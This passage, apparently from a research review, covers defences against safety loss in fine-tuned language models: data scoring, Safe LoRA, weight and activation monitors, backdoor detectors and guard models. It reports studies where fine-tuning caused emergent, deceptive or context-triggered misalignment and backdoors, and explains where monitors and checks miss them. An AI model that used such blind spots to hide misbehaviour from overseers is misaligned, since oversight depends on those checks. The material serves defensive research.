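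To a first approximation, an example's projection onto the danger direction is proportional to how much better the harmfully trained model predicts the example's answer than the starting model does. The score subtracts the safety projection, so it compares the harmful model with the safe one. A developer who has both models could measure the difference in their losses on the example directly.

The starting weights also have to be chosen well. Wang and colleagues computed the scores at starting weights where a small change sharply affects safety. At less sensitive starting weights, the gap fell from 68.7 points to 37.3. Finding the sensitive ones requires first measuring the safety of many versions of the model.

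### Scoring examples by gradient

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies harmful training examples without using a harmful model. It measures a model's tendency to refuse as the raw score for starting an answer with "I", as many refusals do, minus the raw score for starting with "Sure". It then computes the gradient of this difference on a harmful prompt and takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. An example counts as harmful if this product indicates that training on it would lower the tendency to refuse.

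Raw scores have an advantage at the start of training because the difference between two raw scores can already have a large gradient while SafeGrad's safety gradient is still zero.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 problem examples, all of one kind. The identity-shift examples contain nothing openly harmful. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence.

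| Defence | Harmful questions with compliant answers | Red-team conversations | Identity-shift examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Llama Guard, filtering by content | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Summary quality stayed within about two points of undefended fine-tuning. The identity-shift column is the best evidence for using gradients, because a content filter has little to detect there. Safe LoRA, which compares the finished update with the difference between the chat and base models, barely helped in any column.

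GradShield uses scores to filter the fine-tuning data, but tests the model's answers to determine whether it is safe. It fits one or two bell curves to the scores to guess a threshold, removes the examples above it, fine-tunes again and runs the test. If the model fails, GradShield lowers the threshold and repeats the process. When 90% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate was 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after two. Hu and colleagues assume the safety test is reliable and exclude backdoors and coded messages that could get past it.

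The method computes every score at the original weights, so it also can't detect changes in gradient direction later in training. The behavioural test after each round partly protects against this.

### Similarity on selected coordinates

Similarity to harmful updates may be easier to see on some weights than on others. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues compared an update from harmless-looking data that weakened refusals with a matched benign update. They measured each one's cosine similarity to two updates from openly harmful training, first using all the weights in one type of attention matrix and then only a selected 5%.

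| Updates compared | All weights | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-weakening update and harmful update A | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Benign update and harmful update A | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Refusal-weakening update and harmful update B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Benign update and harmful update B | 0.29 | 0.20 |

On the selected weights, the benign update became less similar to the harmful ones, while the refusal-weakening update did not become more similar. This widened the gap in similarity between the two from 0.03 to 0.09 for one harmful update and from 0.01 to 0.03 for the other.

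Some of the widening follows from how the researchers chose the weights. They picked those where the refusal-weakening and benign updates differed most, so the cosine between the two updates fell from 0.62 to −0.06. If the updates have equal lengths, that fall alone would widen any existing gap about 1.7 times. The gap widened about threefold, but the cosines are given to only two decimals, so the true ratio is uncertain.

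The larger difficulty is that the selection used a benign run on the same source examples and answers, which a developer who receives one suspicious update won't have. The developer could instead rank weights by their importance for refusals, but Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could defeat refusals without changing the most important half. A fairer approach would select the weights by comparing several known harmful and benign runs, fix the selection, and then test it on datasets not used to choose it. The published measurement doesn't include that test.

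### Reference directions, benign baselines and error rates

To detect a behaviour from an update, a developer needs a reference direction for that behaviour, a baseline of benign updates and a known error rate. Some monitors work without a reference direction, but what they detect is less specific. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the strongest singular directions of a model's weight change, record how ordinary prompts activate them, and flag any prompt that falls outside the recorded range. In nine tests with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears, this method caught 93–100% of the triggered prompts with fewer than 1% false alarms. An alarm shows only that a prompt uses the changed weights in an unusual way, so somebody still has to check whether the resulting behaviour is harmful.

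With enough benign updates for comparison, a detector can recognise a familiar threat without knowing the direction of the behaviour. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a detector for each of three models, using 400 benign LoRA updates from eight datasets and 100 updates with backdoors. The detector measures the size of the update in each attention matrix, how concentrated it is in a few singular directions, and how heavy-tailed its entries are. Reversing every sign in an update would change none of these measures, so the detector can recognise a pattern of training but can't tell whether an update points along a known behaviour's direction or against it.

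For each model, the detector made no errors on 50 new benign updates and 50 new backdoored ones. With only 50 backdoored updates, its true miss rate could still be up to about 6%. The test backdoors also used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, and the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

The most informative error rates come from monitoring activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track how far fine-tuning moves a model along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They calibrated a monitor for each of four models on four datasets, then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. The monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

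A single cosine would have done much worse. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless mathematics training and harmful medical advice moved the activations in almost the same direction and differed only in distance. Distance alone was not enough either, because two Llama runs moved the activations equally far along the main axis, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven measurements distinguished them. Nghiem and colleagues warn that a new architecture, training method or training length may require recalibration.

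The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common dangerous updates are. They made up 46% of the test checkpoints. If only 1% of updates were dangerous, the same error rates would give about 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones in every 10,000 updates, so two alarms in three would be false.

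## What behavioural tests find after a model passes a weight-level check

Once a developer has reset every flagged weight or projected every suspicious matrix, the model necessarily passes the weight-level check, so passing does not show how it behaves. The best evidence of its behaviour comes from tests that differ from those the repair's designers used. Wu and colleagues' jailbreak results already showed one gap in IRR. The wider tests below cover Safe LoRA, other repairs and constraints, and changes to training data, but not IRR's sign rule.

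### Emergent misalignment after Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA is designed to preserve refusals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether it also prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, then asked it 24 open-ended questions on general subjects. A language model graded the answers, and coherent answers with low alignment scores counted as misaligned.

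They also measured how often the model showed the narrow bad behaviour it had just learned. In this experiment, a good defence should leave that behaviour alone, because a defence that suppresses it may just be blocking learning. The table compares Safe LoRA with a simpler defence that adds 5% harmless instructions and answers to the training data.

| Training data | Broad misalignment, no defence | Safe LoRA | Harmless data added | Taught behaviour, no defence | Safe LoRA | Harmless data added |
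|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 51.6% | 33.7% | 51.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 19.7% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 51.7% | 33.1% | 52.0% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 5.6% | 17.2% |

After Safe LoRA, every matrix had either passed the cosine test or been replaced by its projection, but nearly a fifth of the legal model's answers to general questions were still misaligned, compared with 0.1% before fine-tuning. On average, Safe LoRA cut broad misalignment by 45% and the taught behaviour by 49%, so it did not separate the two. Adding harmless data cut broad misalignment by 87% and hardly changed the taught behaviour.

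A stricter threshold makes Safe LoRA replace more matrices. These average reductions, calculated from the published rates, show what happened as Kaczér and colleagues raised it:

| Threshold | Reduction in broad misalignment | Reduction in taught behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | None (2% increase) |
| 0.3 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 81% |

The two fell almost together, as they would if the method were mainly deleting the update. That explanation fits less well with Safe LoRA's results at a threshold of 0.3, where it did little damage to two harmless tasks. Accuracy on arithmetic with scrambled operators fell from 37.7% to 32.0% in the hardest version, and accuracy on questions in Faroese was slightly higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The tests on harmless tasks did not include the stricter thresholds.

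Those tasks exposed a different weakness in another defence, a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. At the strength chosen for the main comparison, the penalty cut broad misalignment by 92%, slightly more than adding harmless data did. But the model then scored 0–1% on the three versions with changed operators, compared with 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did not lower performance on Faroese questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

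### Eight behaviours instead of one score

Kaczér and colleagues' broad test produces a single percentage, so it can't show which kinds of misalignment survived Safe LoRA. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately on 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested each fine-tuned model without the items on its training dataset's subject. They express each change as a share of the room left to get worse, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. They tested no defences, but their results show what a test of a defence would have to cover.

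| Model | Dangerous content | Deception | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.643 | 0.641 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.275 | 0.446 | −4.1 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.083 | 0.587 | +2.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.032 | 0.425 | +0.9 points |

In both Gemma models, refusals became slightly more common while deception rose sharply. A developer who checked only how the models handled dangerous requests would have found little wrong. The deception scores need careful interpretation because the test items press a model to deny a fact, and the original models already failed 46–70% of them. Gemma-4-31B's score of 0.425 therefore means a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points.

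Most earlier studies rely on a set of eight general questions. Scores on those questions track the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84, but don't show which behaviours changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions while discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on flawed mathematics answers also produced a score of zero while deception rose by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance variation between training runs may account for some of these differences.

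### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that protects another model by screening prompts before they reach it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and tracked each model's safety geometry, or how its activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Granite Guardian refused 85% of 20 harmful prompts before this training. Afterwards it neither refused nor complied with any of them, so it gave no usable warning. The distance between its harmful and harmless activations fell to exactly zero, and so did their similarity to the original model's activations. Both measurements would be zero if every activation in the fine-tuned model were zero, or if the software had replaced invalid numbers with zeros. A numerical fault could therefore explain the study's most dramatic result.

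The damage to WildGuard was milder but is more useful for judging weight-level and activation-level checks. Its refusals fell from seven of the 20 prompts to one. Yet its activations had moved less along the safety directions than those of the other two models, and the main score for separating harmful from harmless prompts had risen slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. A developer relying on either measure would have missed the problem. It was visible in the plain distance between the two groups, which fell from 11.0 to 7.9, and in two scores for similarity to the original model's activations, which fell from 1.00 to 0.83 and 0.30.

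In a larger test judged by Llama Guard, WildGuard caught fewer attacks than before. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% overall, from 10% to 40% on malware and hacking, and from 18.8% to 37.5% on illegal goods and services.

Hossain and colleagues propose a training constraint that penalises movement along 32 directions that distinguish harmful from harmless activations, with the heaviest penalty where the activations are largest. With the constraint, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the 20 prompts, compared with 85% originally, and WildGuard refused 20%, compared with 35%. In the larger test, WildGuard's attack success fell to 3.6%, well below its original rate.

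These results are promising, but the measurements are weak. The small test checks for refusal phrases, which suits a chatbot better than a classifier. By that measure, LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards, which would mean that fine-tuning improved it. The behavioural tests also included no harmless prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

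The constraint also seems to have introduced a new failure. On prompts about physical harm, WildGuard's attack success was 0% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% after fine-tuning with the constraint. The researchers attribute this to poor coverage of physical harm in the 38 harmful prompts used to derive their safety directions. That is plausible, but 10% may be a single prompt out of ten.

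### When a passed check gives false assurance

A safety vector built from refusals contains little information about traits unrelated to refusing. The Gemma results show that deception can rise while refusals hold steady, and there is no reason to expect a repair that only restores refusals to reverse that change. Even for refusals, one stored vector may not be enough. *You Snooze, You Lose* concludes that no single fixed direction can repair every LoRA adapter (the set of low-rank updates from a fine-tuning run).

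Results also look too good when a repair and its test use the same data. Hossain and colleagues computed their safety directions, training penalty and geometry scores from one set of prompts. Granite Guardian's similarity to the original model recovered to 0.98 on those prompts, but the penalty had trained it to stay similar on them.

The same problem arises when every test model comes from one training recipe. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repaired harmfully trained models by removing the two strongest singular directions from each update. This restored refusals to 76–100% in four models whose harmful training had been short and on the attention matrices. When the harmful training of Llama-3.1-8B lasted eight epochs instead of three, the repaired model refused only about a third as often as the original. The team also built a detector that used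 the shape of the update to flag failed repairs, and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tuning runs. It flagged three of 14 failed repairs and passed the other 11.

A model's safety after fine-tuning with SaLoRA, which constrains updates relative to a safety subspace, can depend heavily on the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, a Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA, so that test was too easy to reveal much about the constraint. When 5% of the data was openly harmful, attacks succeeded 84–88% of the time with SaLoRA and 94–96% without it.

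Some bad behaviour appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. They found a similar effect with insecure code framed as educational, which had seemed harmless in the original emergent misalignment experiment. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the training prompts. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data can also create hidden behaviour of this kind, and that adding clean data sometimes strengthens it.

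Dubiński and colleagues changed training data and prompts, not weights, but a test that lacks the context that triggers the behaviour would miss it after any repair. Their results also cast doubt on adding harmless data, the defence that did well in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment. The added data may have made the misalignment conditional instead of removing it, and a test on general questions could not show which had happened.

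A repair can also improve safety by shrinking the whole update. In a control missing from the Safe LoRA paper, Lee and colleagues compared a similar projection with shrinking the update to the same length without changing its direction. The projection restored more refusals than shrinking did after ordinary harmful training, so the choice of directions helped. Against attackers who knew about the defence, it worked no better than shrinking.

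*You Snooze, You Lose* describes an extreme case in which a system trained to repair adapters can meet its safety objective by turning them all into the same adapter, destroying what each one had learned. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) presents a method that removes the part of an update that looks like random noise. Its developers tuned it only on capability scores, but it also restored refusals in Llama models, so a repair can work without using any information about safety.

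Further fine-tuning can undo a repair. Kaczér and colleagues recount an experiment by Turner and colleagues, who used a penalty to keep a model's misalignment narrow. A little more training without the penalty made the misalignment broad. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusals after training on 5,000 harmless ones, so a high refusal rate after a repair is weak evidence that the repair will last. Resetting weights to their aligned values can't be expected to make a model sturdier than the aligned model, which 100 harmless examples were enough to break.

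### A validation plan

To test a sign or magnitude rule, a developer or researcher could start with several fine-tuned models that have gained a measurable skill and stopped refusing some requests. The models should come from at least two base models and more than one training recipe.

1. Fix the rule. Choose the safety vector, the importance prompts and the share of entries to delete using one group of models and prompts. Then apply the rule unchanged to a different group.
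2. Compare it with random masks. For each model, make 19 control edits that delete the same number of entries, with the same total squared size, from each matrix. If the rule is no better than chance, it will beat all 19 only one time in 20.
3. Replace the reference. Repeat the sign test with an unrelated task vector and with the safety vector's signs reversed, the two controls that Wu and colleagues did not run.
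4. Test behaviours and formats that played no part in building the repair. These should include deception, discrimination and sycophancy, as well as jailbreaks, prefilled answers and general questions that contain cues from the fine-tuning data.
5. Measure the costs. Count refusals of harmless requests, and report what share of the newly gained skill remains.
6. Train again. Fine-tune the repaired model and the original aligned model on the same 100 harmless examples, then repeat the behavioural tests on both.

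The random masks need to be matched differently for different rules. IRR deletes entries that matter a great deal for refusals, so a random mask matched only on size could do worse than IRR because its entries are less important, not because of their signs. To isolate the effect of signs, the control should group entries by size and importance, then randomly draw as many from each group as IRR does.

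If a plain magnitude test deletes the largest entries in a delta, a control that deletes other entries can't match both their number and their total squared size, because all the other entries are smaller. In a delta with Gaussian entries, the largest 10% hold about 44% of the total squared size. One control should therefore delete a random 10% of entries to match the number, and another a random 44% to match the squared size. A third should keep every entry but multiply the whole delta by 0.75, which also removes about 44% of the squared size.

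These edits will reduce skill by different amounts, so a fair comparison looks at refusal rates at equal skill. This requires running each edit at several strengths. The measure of skill also has to be fixed in advance. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, repaired models kept 98% of the gain from fine-tuning when measured by how well they predicted the reference text, but only 28% when measured by word overlap with it.

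Measuring refusals also takes more than one test. The same team compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard's verdicts on 91,090 answers, and the two disagreed on about one in ten. In most of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Another of the team's repairs raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of harmless ones.

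About 400 prompts per behaviour would be enough to measure a failure rate near 10% to within three percentage points. A model that passed all 20 prompts in the small guard-model test could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Matched random masks restore as many refusals at equal skill | The claim that the rule finds the harmful changes |
| An unrelated or reversed vector works as well as the safety vector | The claim that the signs carry information about safety |
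| Shrinking the whole delta works as well | The need to sort weights at all |
| Refusals return, but deception or behaviour in special contexts does not improve | The claim that the repaired model is safe, though not the claim that the rule repairs refusals |
| The advantage disappears at equal rates of refusing harmless requests | The claim that the repair restores judgement about which requests are harmful |
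| The repaired model loses its refusals sooner than the original does | The claim that the repair returned the model to its earlier state |
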